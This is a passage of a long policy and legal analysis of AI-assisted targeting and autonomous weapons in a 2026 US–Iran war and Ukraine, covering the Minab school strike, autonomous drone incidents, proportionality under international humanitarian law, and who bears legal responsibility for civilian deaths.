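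People were making deadly mistakes before they had this software. Crootof cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents that found misidentification caused half of the cases of civilian harm in Afghanistan. Larry Lewis, who has advised the Pentagon on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such errors often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI can speed up these errors if it just copies current military tasks. He said that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, "so they don't get them". He also wants militaries to assess the results of operations that used AI, because otherwise they cannot tell whether their tools are making things better or worse.

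A commentary from RUSI proposes moving human judgment to an earlier stage, when people have full information and no time pressure. This could work well for deliberate targets, but an early judgment can go out of date. Analysts had years to consider the building in Minab, and their label was correct when they applied it. Someone would still have to check shortly before the attack that nothing had changed, and software could help by flagging the few targets that had changed.

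## Does the war in Iran tell us anything about autonomous weapons?

We can learn only a little about autonomous weapons from the war in Iran. There is no public evidence that any weapon used to attack targets in the war chose those targets itself, so we can't judge from it how such weapons perform. The war is relevant to one part of Hehir's warning, that human approval of a machine's suggestions can become nominal. She also cites a US Navy test in which a drone boat capsized a tugboat, but that accident had little to do with AI. Much better evidence about autonomous weapons came three months after her essay, when a Russian drone killed three people near a gas station in Ukraine.

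### Two technologies or one path?

Maven's record is little guide to how an autonomous drone would perform, because the two are very different pieces of engineering. Maven runs in a headquarters, draws on many sources of intelligence, and gives its results to people who can wait, ask for more information or refuse. A drone has only the sensors and computer it carries, and may have only a few seconds to act. An underwater drone often can't contact anyone before it has to act. Shanahan, the former head of Project Maven, discussed this problem in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI, Drones, and the Iran War*, a panel held more than three months into the war. He added that AI models drift from their intended performance as they meet new conditions, and that updating them under water is hard.

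Under Pentagon Directive 3000.09, Shanahan explained, a weapon that selects its own targets must pass two senior-level reviews, one before design and one before fielding, but a weapon sent to a fixed coordinate does not need them. The directive restricts autonomous weapons without banning them, and Congress has passed no law on the subject.

The argument for seeing one path starts with the officer who approves the strike. If the officer approves everything on the list, removing the officer doesn't change who gets bombed. In The National's *AI at war in Iran* (2026), Nilza Amaral of Chatham House worried that automation bias could make targeting "a mere formality". *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* takes a similar view, defining AI weapons by whether AI is involved in targeting, advising or deciding. In *Agentic warfare and the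 role of the human*, Project Ploughshares asks whether control is meaningful when an operator approves a decision but cannot understand the software's reasoning.

This argument is strongest for targets that appear during an operation. Shanahan said the whole process for those can take less than ten minutes, and that pressure to find more targets could lead to rubber-stamping. But a nominal check is easier to fix than a missing one, because a commander can order more time for review, while nobody can add a reviewer to a drone that has already lost contact.

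It is still unknown whether human reviews of targets in Iran were nominal. If they were, the US military has already accepted something close to machine target selection, and it would have less reason to resist autonomous weapons, which select targets openly. That would support Hehir's move from AI-assisted targeting to autonomous weapons.

### Did any weapon choose its own targets?

The most likely American candidate for an autonomous weapon is LUCAS, a one-way attack drone copied from Iran's Shahed that costs about $35,000. Central Command first used it in combat in this war. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that "hundreds" of American uncrewed platforms of all kinds had taken part by April 7.

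Central Command says LUCAS is designed to operate autonomously. As Good Morning America pointed out, under Pentagon policy that word can describe a weapon whose target a person has already designated. The Washington Times (2026) reported that LUCAS can complete its route despite jamming and carry out a potentially lethal strike without human oversight. If an officer picked a radar site before launch and Iran then jammed the drone's signal, the drone could still fly on and hit the radar. Nobody would have supervised the last part of the flight, but the officer would have chosen the target.

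Lauren Kahn, a co-author of the West Point experiment, told the paper that LUCAS "is not an autonomous weapon system". She helped write the Pentagon's directive, so she is defending a distinction she helped to draw, but her description fits what the military has made public. Some doubt remains because when senators asked Major General Steve Marks, who heads the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group, how LUCAS uses AI, he said he would have to answer in a classified setting.

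Iran launched thousands of cheap drones that had no AI "as far as we can tell", Shanahan said. Amy McAuliffe, a former senior CIA official on the same panel, said preprogrammed drones had carried out most of the attacks. The panelists had three months of attacks to go on, unlike the Arab Gulf States Institute's *The Next Battlefield*, a prewar article which said that Shaheds "seemingly have integrated AI". Their judgment may not hold for the later fighting, because McAuliffe also thought it credible that Russia was sending Iran improved drones with AI guidance.

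The same article says that Israel's Harop, a drone that circles in search of targets, can identify and strike them without prior human direction. This is evidence of the drone's capability, but it does not show how Israel used it in Iran.

Kahn noted that two air defense systems, the Patriot missile battery and the Navy's Aegis, have operated in autonomous modes for decades. If crews used those modes against incoming Iranian missiles, the war did include autonomous weapons in the ordinary sense, though they were aimed at missiles and drones.

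The autonomous swarm in Hehir's example still did not exist in June. Feldstein told the panel he could not point to a true AI-enabled swarm anywhere in the world. In Ukraine, he said, one operator might control five or perhaps ten drones at once.

### The drone boat and the tugboat

Hehir describes a "rogue drone" that capsized a tugboat after escaping human control for only three minutes. This happened on June 23, 2025, in a southern California harbor. The fullest account is a passage from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, reproduced in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026).

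Support boats were towing drone boats out to sea, with the drones' engines in neutral and their autonomy software off. An operator on the dock accidentally sent one drone a message that disabled its safety lock, and its autonomy mode came on. In that mode the drone had to stay 80 meters from every other object, which was impossible while it was tied to a towboat. It sped up, slowed down and swerved back and forth in front of the towboat, whose captain could not take control of it. The towboat capsized and threw the captain into the water. For reasons that remain unclear, the drone then turned and sped toward the overturned boat until another captain steered into its path. A third towboat picked up the man in the water, who had no serious injuries.

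The three minutes include the rescue, so the drone capsized the boat even faster than Hehir implies. She credits the Coast Guard with the rescue. The Navy called the Coast Guard, according to DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*, but in Manson's account the other towboats got there first.

A Navy spokesperson blamed an "inadvertent command" that turned on the engine. David Jeans of Reuters quoted a person with direct knowledge who also blamed software problems, including poor communication between the boat's own systems and the external autonomy program. Both explanations could be right, since a well-designed boat should not set off because of one mistaken message. Engineers later added a physical button to block accidental commands and made the boats display their mode prominently. After a drone boat rammed a stalled one in another test,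 the Pentagon paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied some of the autonomy software.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1561* (2026) lists the accident, but a rule about keeping 80 meters away doesn't require AI in the sense that Hehir means elsewhere. The accident is also a poor example of AI targeting, because the drone had no target to choose and no account suggests that software misidentified anything. It does clearly illustrate how people can be unable to stop an autonomous machine, and how a sensible rule can produce dangerous behavior in a situation its designers had not expected.

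### What can a weapon recognize?

Hehir writes that autonomous weapons "cannot distinguish between a combatant and a child". She cites no test, and this is probably too strong as a claim about image recognition. Software can find people in images and could plausibly estimate their height or detect a rifle. It is much less certain that it could do so reliably from a moving drone, through smoke or trees.

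The people who build these systems are cautious. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting catches "less than half of the targets" because the rest are camouflaged. That figure doesn't measure how often the systems attack the wrong target. But his company and every other Ukrainian drone maker the paper interviewed said they leave the final decision to a human operator, which Matviyuk said was to protect civilians. His caution is more convincing because he wants to reduce the operator's role over time.

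Hehir's claim is stronger as a point about law. The law of war protects civilians unless they are taking a direct part in the fighting, and it protects soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. A person's shape on camera doesn't show whether these conditions apply. A sixteen-year-old firing at a patrol may be a lawful target, while a grown man carrying a rifle to guard his sheep is not. Software might detect raised hands, but a soldier could be raising them to climb out of a trench, and a wounded soldier may make no gesture at all. Someone has to judge what the person is doing and intends to do, which people also get wrong.

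A weapon that targets only radars doesn't need to distinguish children from soldiers, but it still has to avoid killing a child who is standing next to the radar.

### The deaths in Zaporizhzhia

On July 6, 2026, Russian drones attacked a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men, aged 41 and 48, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026). Moffett writes that they were running for shelter. In August, a New York Times investigation concluded that AI had guided the drone that killed them.

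The Insider summarizes what Ukrainian officials and the specialists who examined the wreckage told the Times. Operators sent the drone toward a particular gas station, and on the final stretch it chose a target by itself, using software trained to recognize propane tanks. It failed to get around a building near the station and exploded close by.

Ukraine has an interest in publicizing such a case, but there is physical evidence. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reported that the wreckage contained a small Nvidia computer and unencrypted recognition software, so investigators could read what the drone was looking for.

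People chose to attack a gas station in a city, so the drone was not "fully autonomous", as it was described in some headlines. Still, it meets the usual definition of an autonomous weapon, because nobody approved the particular tank it was going to hit. Its fatal error was failing to fly around a building while looking for a propane tank. Hehir warns about a different error, in which a weapon mistakes a student for a soldier, so better recognition would not have prevented the explosion that killed these three people. A human pilot might have avoided the building but then blown up the tank.

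Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia caused without a human in the loop. The UN and the Red Cross renewed their call for a treaty the day after the investigation appeared, according to Ludwig's *The UN and Red Cross Are Calling for Restrictions on AI Drones* (2026). The known deaths are very few compared with the at least 437 civilians who died in Ukraine that July, according to UN figures in Associated Press' *Russian drones kill a woman and 9-year-old son at home* (2026). Moffett argues that AI decision support has so far been deadlier for civilians than autonomous weapons. He counts Minab as an example, though AI's role there is uncertain, but the reports about Lavender in Gaza would probably support his view without it.

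### Would better weapons be safer?

Hehir's worry about weapons that hunt chosen people would grow as recognition software improved. Software that can learn to recognize propane tanks could also learn to find one politician in a crowd, or everyone in a certain kind of religious dress. A human pilot might refuse to hunt such people. Greater accuracy protects civilians only if whoever launches the weapon wants to protect them. Hehir gives no example of an autonomous weapon used this way, so this part of her case is a prediction.

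There is more evidence that the technology will spread. Semafor reported that the computer found in Zaporizhzhia is one Nvidia does not sell in Russia, but that buyers can get it through resale markets. McAuliffe told the Council on Foreign Relations that crashed Shaheds contained commercial parts from Europe, China and the United States. Iran began giving Russia parts and blueprints for these drones in about 2022, and Russia has since added AI to improve their guidance and targeting. Feldstein worried about attackers who fit explosives to ten or twenty consumer drones. Terrorists can already use such drones without AI, but autonomy would make them harder to jam and reduce the need for skilled pilots.

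The evidence for accidental escalation is weaker. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez that he fears "flash wars" that spiral out of control as quickly as a flash crash in the stock market. He argues that militaries might prefer to keep people in charge but will fear losing to an enemy whose machines decide faster, even if those machines decide badly. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, likewise expects drone swarms to overwhelm people's ability to respond, which would give defenders a strong reason to automate. The mechanism is plausible, but it is a forecast, and Hehir cites no real case.

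Iran is not such a case either. Its leaders deliberately spread the war to the Gulf states, mostly with preprogrammed drones. McAuliffe called this "horizontal escalation", meaning that Iran extended the war to more countries instead of using more advanced weapons.

### Could autonomy spare civilians?

Shanahan told the panel that people tend to expect machines to be infallible and forget how many mistakes humans make. Feldstein compared autonomous weapons with self-driving cars, which he believes are probably far safer overall than human drivers, though the public holds them to a stricter standard. A drone also has no life of its own to protect, so it could wait for a better look when a frightened soldier would shoot.

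Resistance to jamming might help too. A remotely piloted drone that loses its signal could crash into a house, whereas one that guides itself may still reach the target a person chose. But it would also keep going if an ambulance stopped beside the target after the signal was lost.

Autonomy would reduce harm only if the weapon made fewer deadly mistakes than people do when attacking similar targets in similar conditions. Shanahan wants militaries to compare humans, machines and the two working together after each operation, and he said the answer has to come from data, not instinct. No such comparison is public for Iran. Matviyuk thinks autonomous targeting works best in large offensives against targets that are not camouflaged. A column of tanks in open desert would suit it much better than a gas station in a city.

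Commanders would also have to resist using safer weapons more often. Suppose piloted drones carry out 300 attacks and wrongly kill civilians in 2 percent of them, or six attacks. If autonomous drones halve the error rate to 1 percent, but the military carries out 1,000 attacks because it no longer needs pilots, the number of attacks that wrongly kill civilians rises to ten. Autonomous drones could still be the safer choice if the 700 extra attacks replaced artillery fire that would have killed more people.

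## Can a thousand lawful strikes add up to something the law should forbid?

They can. International humanitarian law limits the civilian harm a military may expect from each attack, but it sets no limit for a whole campaign. Hehir is right that a military could kill thousands of civilians without making an unlawful decision. But this gap is much older than AI, and existing law covers more of it than she acknowledges. Iran is also a weak example, because the bombing there killed far fewer civilians per target than her thought experiment assumes.

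### The three rules

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Most apply to an "attack", which The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law defines as an act of violence against an adversary, whether offensive or defensive.

Distinction means that a military may aim only at combatants and military objectives. An object such as a warehouse is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying it would offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* points out that those words require an attacker to consider what the object is now. An attacker in doubt about a school or another normally civilian building must presume it is civilian.

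An attack on a lawful target must still be proportionate. Militaries must not launch it if they expect the civilian harm to be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. Because the rule compares expected harm with expected advantage, an unexpected death does not make a strike disproportionate. *Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities* (Gillard, 2018) examines how militaries should assess the expected harm.

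Precautions are the steps a military takes to avoid civilian harm. It must do everything feasible to verify its targets and choose weapons and tactics that spare civilians. If several targets offer a similar advantage, it must choose the one that endangers civilians least. It must take "constant care" to spare civilians throughout its operations. According to an expert report from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), precautions and proportionality are separate conditions, and civilian harm from a strike can be lawful only if the attacker meets both.

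Neither the United States nor Israel is a party to the Protocol, but both are bound by customary law, the rules that states follow because they believe they are legally obliged to. All three rules have customary versions. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual includes them, and Israel's Supreme Court applied distinction and proportionality as customary law in a 2006 judgment on targeted killings. The disputes are mostly about details. For example, Just Security notes that the US considers it enough to believe, reasonably and in good faith, that a target is lawful, even if that belief turns out to be wrong.

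Hehir misstates the proportionality rule when she writes that militaries weigh civilian harm "against military necessity". Necessity is a separate principle, about whether there is a military reason to attack something at all, and a strike can be necessary in that sense and still be disproportionate. The correction helps her argument slightly, because the military advantage that harm is weighed against is specific to each strike and can change during a war. A commander might call the whole campaign necessary, but would still have to justify the thousandth strike by what that strike would achieve.

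### The arithmetic of a thousand strikes

Suppose a military plans 1,000 strikes and expects each to kill three civilians. Lawyers review the strikes one at a time and correctly find that each passes the proportionality test. The military expects to kill 3,000 civilians in total, and nobody has made an unlawful decision. Sari's *Indiscriminate attacks and the proportionality rule* describes proportionality as an "absolute ceiling" on the civilian harm that an attack may be expected to cause. That ceiling applies to each attack and doesn't limit the number of attacks.

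The total number of deaths is also much more predictable than the number from any one strike. An officer approving a single strike may reasonably hope that it will kill nobody, but the commander responsible for all 1,000 cannot. If the number of deaths varies independently between strikes, with a standard deviation of five, the total will fall between about 2,700 and 3,300 in 19 cases out of 20. The commander therefore knows the most about the overall harm, but the proportionality test mainly concerns individual strikes.

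The actual death rate in Iran was much lower. Feldstein (2026), in *The Unintended Consequences of Iran’s Asymmetric Strategy and America’s AI War*, puts the dead at 1,700 or more by the April ceasefire, when American forces had hit over 13,000 targets. That is about one death for every eight targets, so 1,000 strikes would kill about 130 people. The calculation is rough because the death toll is a minimum and Israeli strikes caused some of the deaths. But even a toll three times as high would mean 0.4 deaths per target, not three. The school in Minab alone accounts for about a tenth of Feldstein's figure, and its pupils did not die in a strike on a military objective that someone had judged important enough to justify the expected civilian deaths.

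Hehir's example still works as a test of the law, because a campaign against fighters in crowded apartment buildings could easily average closer to three deaths per strike.

### Does AI add deaths or bring them forward?

If a military without AI could hit 50 targets a day, the 1,000 strikes would take 20 days. With AI they might take one. The expected toll is 3,000 either way, and the faster campaign could save lives if it ended the war sooner.

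But a slower campaign might never reach the end of its list. If the two sides agreed to a ceasefire after ten days, the military would not strike the remaining 500 targets, and 1,500 people would survive. The slower pace would also give some civilians time to leave and planners a chance to learn from their early mistakes.

AI might also lengthen the list of targets. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) points out that the law permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them. Armies have usually held back for moral or practical reasons, or because they could not find and strike everything. He compares a human-led process that identifies 100 lawful targets in a year with an AI system that produces 50 a day. Over a year, the AI system would produce more than 180 times as many. As armies become able to attack more of what the law permits,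 the restraint that came from their limited capacity disappears.

Shereshevsky says this argument is theoretical, and he leaves open whether armies in a bitter urban war would destroy much less without AI. There is also some evidence that moral restraint might survive. In an experiment he ran with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, participants were less willing to approve a strike when the information came from an AI decision-support system than when it came from human intelligence officers, especially if the strike would cause a lot of civilian harm. The difference disappeared when the information was more detailed. The experiment studied how people approve strikes, so it cannot settle how many an army would carry out.

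In Iran, AI probably sped up the killing more than it added to the death toll. Much of the opening target list was years old, and finding targets does not seem to have been the main limit on the bombing. Feldstein quotes Katrina Manson's claim that Maven with language models could support 5,000 targets a day. That is five times the number American forces hit on the first day, and their pace fell after that.

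The supply of missiles was a more obvious limit. By May, the US had fired over 1,000 Tomahawks and about half of its extended-range stealth cruise missiles, according to Feldstein. Ynet's *US faces 4-year missile rebuild as Iran nuclear sites remain possible targets* (2026) reported that in late July the Pentagon described the campaign as "on hold" amid concern about its stocks. A military with plenty of cheap bombs and an enemy hidden in a city would gain much more from software that finds targets.

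### Can existing law handle the total?

Several states, including Britain and Germany, declared when they ratified the Protocol that they would judge the military advantage of an attack as a whole, not part by part. This makes sense when the value of each strike depends on the others. Destroying one of ten bridges across a river may achieve nothing if trucks can use the other nine, but destroying all ten could stop an army.

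If a day of 1,000 coordinated strikes counts as one attack, someone has to weigh all 3,000 expected deaths together. In a separate article, Gillard discusses applying the same standard to both sides of the proportionality assessment. That would stop a military from weighing the advantage of the whole operation against only the deaths from each part.

Adding everything up would often make no difference, though. If each strike gains enough to justify three deaths, and the gains are independent, then 1,000 strikes gain enough to justify 3,000 deaths. The total can fail the test only if the gains overlap or the harm compounds.

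The military gains from several strikes overlap when one strike would have been enough. Suppose a supply road crosses ten bridges, so that destroying any one of them cuts the road, and each strike is expected to kill three civilians. If ten officers each assess one bridge, each might credit that strike with the full value of cutting the road. Together they would expect to kill 30 civilians, although one strike could have cut the road with three expected deaths. Harm compounds when a city loses things that could have replaced each other. Hospitals may cope with the loss of one power station, but not with the loss of all of them.

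Fast, separate approvals make both mistakes more likely. But software that shows every target on one map could help a planner notice that all ten bridges are on the same road.

The larger problem with judging an attack as a whole is that nobody has agreed where the attack ends. A commander could define the attack as the entire campaign and claim winning the war as the advantage, and very few civilian death tolls would look excessive compared with that.

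The duty of constant care offers another answer because it covers military operations as well as single attacks. Diamond and van Benthem argue that existing law already covers some cumulative mental harm. They base this on that duty, proportionality, and the general duty to protect civilians from the dangers of military operations, and they say warring parties must set up a framework for applying these protections. If planners must consider the accumulated fear their strikes cause, it would be odd to let them ignore the accumulated deaths.

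The duty to verify targets could also apply well before the final approval. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) divides the use of these systems into legal qualification, classification, and identification or location, and examines precautions on that basis. A bad rule for classifying targets could cause the same mistake thousands of times, so checking the rule would prevent more errors than checking each target again. If software has listed ten bridges, a commander can hardly claim that there was no choice between them.

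However, requiring precautions doesn't set a maximum for total deaths. A careful staff could take every feasible precaution and still expect 3,000 deaths. Feasibility also depends on the time available, so a commander who orders a very fast campaign may reduce the precautions reviewers can take. Precautions could limit the total only if they also applied to the commander's schedule.

### An exhausted target list

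The military advantage of a strike can shrink as a war goes on, which in principle makes the thousandth strike harder to justify than the first. While Iran still has an air force, bombing a hangar may gain a great deal. Once its aircraft can no longer fly, bombing another hangar gains little, so an officer who would have accepted three civilian deaths on the first day should accept fewer, or none.

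Iran is a useful test because American planners reportedly began to run out of good targets. On the day Hehir's essay appeared, *‘Bridges next, then Electric Power Plants!’ Trump threatens Iran’s infrastructure* (Walker, 2026) cited a Politico report that the Pentagon was running short of strategically important targets. Feldstein wrote that planners had largely exhausted Iran's high-value targets by the ceasefire, which fits Admiral Cooper's reported "mostly exhausted" remark in July. If the law worked as it should, officers would have become willing to accept less civilian harm per strike during these months.

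But valuable targets can remain after a list is exhausted. In May, Oman Observer's *As Trump weighs return to conflict in Iran* reported that there was "no shortage of targets", including untouched energy facilities and missile sites that Iran seemed to have dug out. EurAsian Times' *U.S. Draws Up New Iran “Hit List”* (2026) described a new list of underground sites and mobile launchers that would be harder to find and destroy. Intelligence reports cited by Feldstein suggested that Iran had restored 30 of its 33 missile sites along the Strait of Hormuz. Destroying a repaired launcher aimed at tankers could offer as much military advantage as it did in March, and destroying the last working radar on a coast may offer more than destroying one of ten.

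When the bombing resumed in July, many of the targets had an obvious military use, including coastal radars, anti-ship missile launchers and small attack boats, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. war against Iran enters a new phase* (2026). But American forces also appeared to hit a railway bridge more than 700 miles from the strait. Captain Tim Hawkins of Central Command said the distant targets included infrastructure that helped Iran send weapons and supplies to the contested area. Whether the military advantage of hitting the bridge was "direct" depends on how much of Iran's weaponry used the line and whether the trains had another route, and neither fact is public.

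Lillis reported in *With bombing campaign unlikely to change Iran’s posture according to US intel* that the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency thought the renewed bombing was unlikely to change Iran's negotiating position. The strikes could still have had a military advantage, because destroying a missile can protect a ship even if Tehran refuses to negotiate. But on the usual reading of the law, political pressure doesn't count as a military advantage, so if pressure had been the only benefit of bombing a power station, any civilian deaths would have been disproportionate.

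The scale of the strikes did fall. American forces hit about 140 targets in the round they completed on July 11, according to CENTCOM's *U.S. Forces Finish Latest Round of Strikes Against Iran* (2026), compared with 1,000 on the first day of the war. Military lawyers may have rejected targets that were no longer worth the risk to civilians, but the military may also have run short of missiles, or President Trump may have decided to fight a smaller war. Without the assessments for individual strikes, nobody outside the military can tell whether officers became less willing to accept civilian harm.

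### Should the law count totals?

Some scholars want to change the law or add to it. Researchers at Georgetown Law's project on cumulative civilian harm argue that the law governs individual attacks and the decision to use force but does not adequately require decision-makers to consider how harm builds up. They are interviewing senior military and political figures in the US, Britain and Israel to learn whether those figures consider cumulative harm anyway. One possible standard, strategic proportionality, would require states to weigh that harm against clearly defined strategic objectives.

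It is hard to decide how much cumulative harm would be too much. An article on Gaza in Just Security calls cumulative civilian harm "a concept in development" and counts trauma, economic decline and ruined infrastructure as well as deaths. These are hard to measure during a war. Governments also choose their own objectives, and one that wanted to topple an enemy regime might accept enormous civilian harm. A fixed limit would avoid that problem but create a worse one, because a defender could hide among civilians to make the attacker reach the limit sooner.

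Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany have explored a narrower change. For strikes planned with AI decision support, the law could presume a strike illegal above a fixed level of civilian harm, or allow civilian harm only when the target is of high value. Shereshevsky acknowledges that high value would be hard to define and that this rule, too, might encourage defenders to put soldiers among civilians. The change would also not cover strikes planned without AI support, even if those strikes were less accurate. A limit of two civilian deaths per strike would still allow 2,000 deaths in 1,000 strikes.

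The law on when states may use force applies to some extent to the strikes as a whole, since self-defence must be proportionate overall. But lawyers disagree about how far that rule restrains a war already under way, and the US can veto any attempt by the UN Security Council to enforce it.

### How old is the gap?

Hehir writes that AI-enabled targeting can cause "unprecedented civilian death tolls, similar to those of indiscriminate bombing". In one such bombing, American aircraft killed about 100,000 people in Tokyo on a single night in March 1945. At three deaths per strike, it would take about 33,000 strikes to kill that many.

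The Protocol addressed that kind of bombing by forbidding militaries to treat several separate targets in a city as one. They could still attack the same targets one by one if each attack met the other rules. Precise weapons made this practical long before language models did. By Feldstein's account, the 2,000 people who worked on targeting in the 2003 Iraq war generated about 20,000 strikes. American forces hit fewer targets than that in Iran before the April ceasefire.

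AI widens the old gap by removing the need for most of those 2,000 people. This matters most for militaries that never had such a staff, and for long wars in which the need to find the next target holds an army back.

### What the law fails to do

Hehir's claim that international law "cannot account for" accumulated destruction is right if she means that no rule limits the total or clearly requires anyone to calculate it. But "cannot" is too strong, because a government could, without a new treaty, treat a day of strikes as one attack or apply the duty of constant care to the whole campaign.

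The law may also become harder to apply at speed. Someone has to notice that ten bridges are on the same road, and ten officers approving strikes at the same time may not see it. This is an inference, since there is no public record of how officers assessed proportionality in the Iran war.

Showing that militaries are breaking the law would require different evidence. The New York Times verified damage to at least 22 schools and 17 health facilities in Iran, according to Feldstein, while the Iranian Red Crescent counted 763 schools and 316 health facilities. Damage alone doesn't prove a violation, because the blast from a lawful strike can hit the building next door. If many of those strikes did break the existing rules, a limit on totals would probably help little, since a commander who ignores the rules for individual strikes is unlikely to respect a cumulative limit.

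## Who is responsible when an AI-assisted strike kills civilians?

Hehir asks who bears responsibility when "something goes catastrophically wrong" and innocent civilians die. For the strike on the school in Minab, the best legal answer is the United States as a state, whatever part AI played. Convicting a commander or an officer would be much harder, because most of the relevant crimes require more than carelessness. The software companies face little legal risk. As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that the US had disciplined or charged anyone, or paid the families.

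### The state

Under international law, a state is responsible for what its armed forces and intelligence agencies do. If they break the rules on targeting, the state owes reparation, even if no one proves that a particular officer meant to do harm. The US is therefore responsible for the mistake at Minab whether it began in the Defense Intelligence Agency's (DIA's) database, at Central Command or in the way officers used Maven.

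Just Security's analysis finds two probable breaches. American forces aimed at a building that was a civilian object, and they apparently did not do everything feasible to verify the target first. The American view that a good-faith belief that a target is military is enough offers some defense against the first charge, but only if the belief was reasonable. An officer attacking a launcher that appeared ten minutes earlier could plead lack of time, but that excuse is much weaker for planners who had a fixed building on file for years, in a place that commercial satellites could photograph.

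Just Security also asks whether anyone reassessed the target after the first missile hit. A teacher said that less than a minute passed between the first two missiles. If that is right, there was no time to reassess. The decision that needs explaining would then be the earlier one, to send several missiles in quick succession at a building whose file was years out of date.

Customary law and the Pentagon's own rules also require the US to investigate credible allegations like these. The main obstacle is enforcement. The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute between two states only if both have accepted its jurisdiction, and UN human rights bodies can't order a government to pay.

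### What the UN investigators found

On September 17, a UN fact-finding mission reported "reasonable grounds" to believe that the US had committed a war crime at Minab by launching an indiscriminate attack that harmed civilians or civilian objects. It reached the same conclusion about a strike on a sports complex in Lamerd that killed 22 people. Central Command denies carrying out the Lamerd strike. The mission is a panel of independent experts set up by the UN Human Rights Council in 2022. The Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission's findings are not legally binding but could help future efforts to bring cases in international courts.

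Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026), published by the campaigning site Antiwar.com, says the mission concluded that the US "intentionally targeted" the school building in Minab. The mission evidently meant that American forces aimed at the building and hit it, not that they knew it was full of children. In the passages Anzalone quotes, the mission called the failure to identify the school "beyond mere negligence" and found that the US had acted with "the requisite mental element of recklessness".

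White House spokesperson Anna Kelly accused the Human Rights Council of "spouting unserious nonsense", and the State Department said it gave the findings no credibility. Neither response, as the Associated Press reported it, addressed the evidence about verification. The same report accused Iran's government of crimes against humanity against its own people, which makes the mission hard to dismiss as biased toward Tehran. However, "reasonable grounds" is a much lower standard of proof than a criminal conviction requires.

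Months earlier, Human Rights Watch had said in a March statement, *Middle East conflict attacks on civilians and harms to children must end* (2026), that the US should investigate the strike as a war crime.

### Careless or reckless?

Lawyers disagree about whether anyone committed a crime, and much depends on whether an officer was negligent or reckless. Negligence means failing to notice a risk that the officer should have noticed, while recklessness means noticing the risk and going ahead anyway. A planner who sees that the newest photograph in a target file is seven years old, and approves the strike without asking for another, looks reckless. If the program never displayed the date and the planner never thought about it, the planner was at most negligent.

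Just Security concludes that the Minab strike was probably not a war crime. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, prosecutors must normally prove intent and knowledge, so even gross negligence is not enough. Based on the facts known in March, nobody in the targeting chain seemed to have realized that the building was a school.

Marta Bo, a researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, takes a harsher view. In the institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), she accepts that failing to take precautions is not in itself a war crime, but argues that a gross failure to verify a target can be evidence of intent, knowledge or recklessness. She considers the failure at Minab so plain, and the result so foreseeable, that those responsible could hardly deny intending an unlawful attack or consciously accepting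 the risk of one.

Both analyses find serious failures of precaution, which would be enough to make the US responsible as a state. They disagree about individual guilt, partly because they differ on what mental state it requires. The Rome Statute's general rule leaves little room for convictions based on recklessness. But the UN's tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as sufficient in 2003, in a case about attacks on Sarajevo's civilians, and the fact-finding mission did the same for Minab. A court applying customary law might therefore convict someone whom the International Criminal Court would acquit.

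Bo seems to go too far on intent, since there is no public evidence that anyone wanted to hit a school. Recklessness is more plausible, and the case for it has strengthened since she wrote. If CNN's sources are right, senior commanders knew that the intelligence behind their targets was years old and bypassed the warnings. But a commander could not learn from a general warning that one particular building was a school. And if Bloomberg's sources are right that Maven flagged nothing, some of the officers involved may have been unaware of any risk.

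Long target lists make recklessness harder to judge. Suppose each building on a list of 1,000 has an independent 1 percent chance of having become civilian since anyone last checked. The chance that all 1,000 are still military is about 1 in 23,000. A commander who strikes them all is almost certain to hit a civilian building, without having a strong reason to doubt any single target. It is unclear whether a court would call that recklessness. If it would not, a military could make its officers less likely to be prosecuted by spreading a known risk over more targets.

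### Commanders

A prosecutor could charge a commander with intentionally ordering an attack on civilians, but in the Minab case that charge would probably fail for lack of intent. The alternative is command responsibility, which makes superiors liable for failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes.

Under the Rome Statute, the fault required for command responsibility is met if a military commander "should have known" of a subordinate's crime. Just Security describes a stricter test, that the commander knew of the violation or consciously disregarded clear information about it, but the statute applies that test to civilian superiors. The larger obstacle is that a subordinate must have committed a crime, and if everyone below the commander was merely negligent, there was no war crime.

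Jurisdiction is another problem, because the US is not a party to the Rome Statute. Iran could accept the International Criminal Court's jurisdiction over crimes on its territory, but the court could then also prosecute the Iranian officials whom the UN mission accused. The American War Crimes Act covers murder and intentional serious injury but excludes collateral damage and lawful attacks. It also lets the defense secretary, who runs the institution under suspicion, advise the Justice Department on whether to prosecute.

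### The officers who prepared and approved the target

The most realistic charge against an individual is dereliction of duty, a crime under Article 92 of the U.S. Uniform Code of Military Justice. A prosecutor would have to show that an officer had a duty, knew or should have known about it, and willfully or negligently failed to perform it, but not that the officer meant to hit a school.

It is hard to identify the responsible officer. According to Just Security, targeting officers, military lawyers and the commanders who approve a strike all share the duty to verify the target. At Minab, a lawyer who relied on the DIA's label would have missed the error because the label itself was wrong. Each person in the chain could say that someone else should have checked.

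An officer who expected Maven to flag old intelligence might also argue that relying on it was reasonable. That defense should depend on what the military told its officers. The officer was careless if training had made clear that Maven did not check the age of the data, but if training had implied that it did, more of the fault lies with whoever deployed the program and wrote the instructions.

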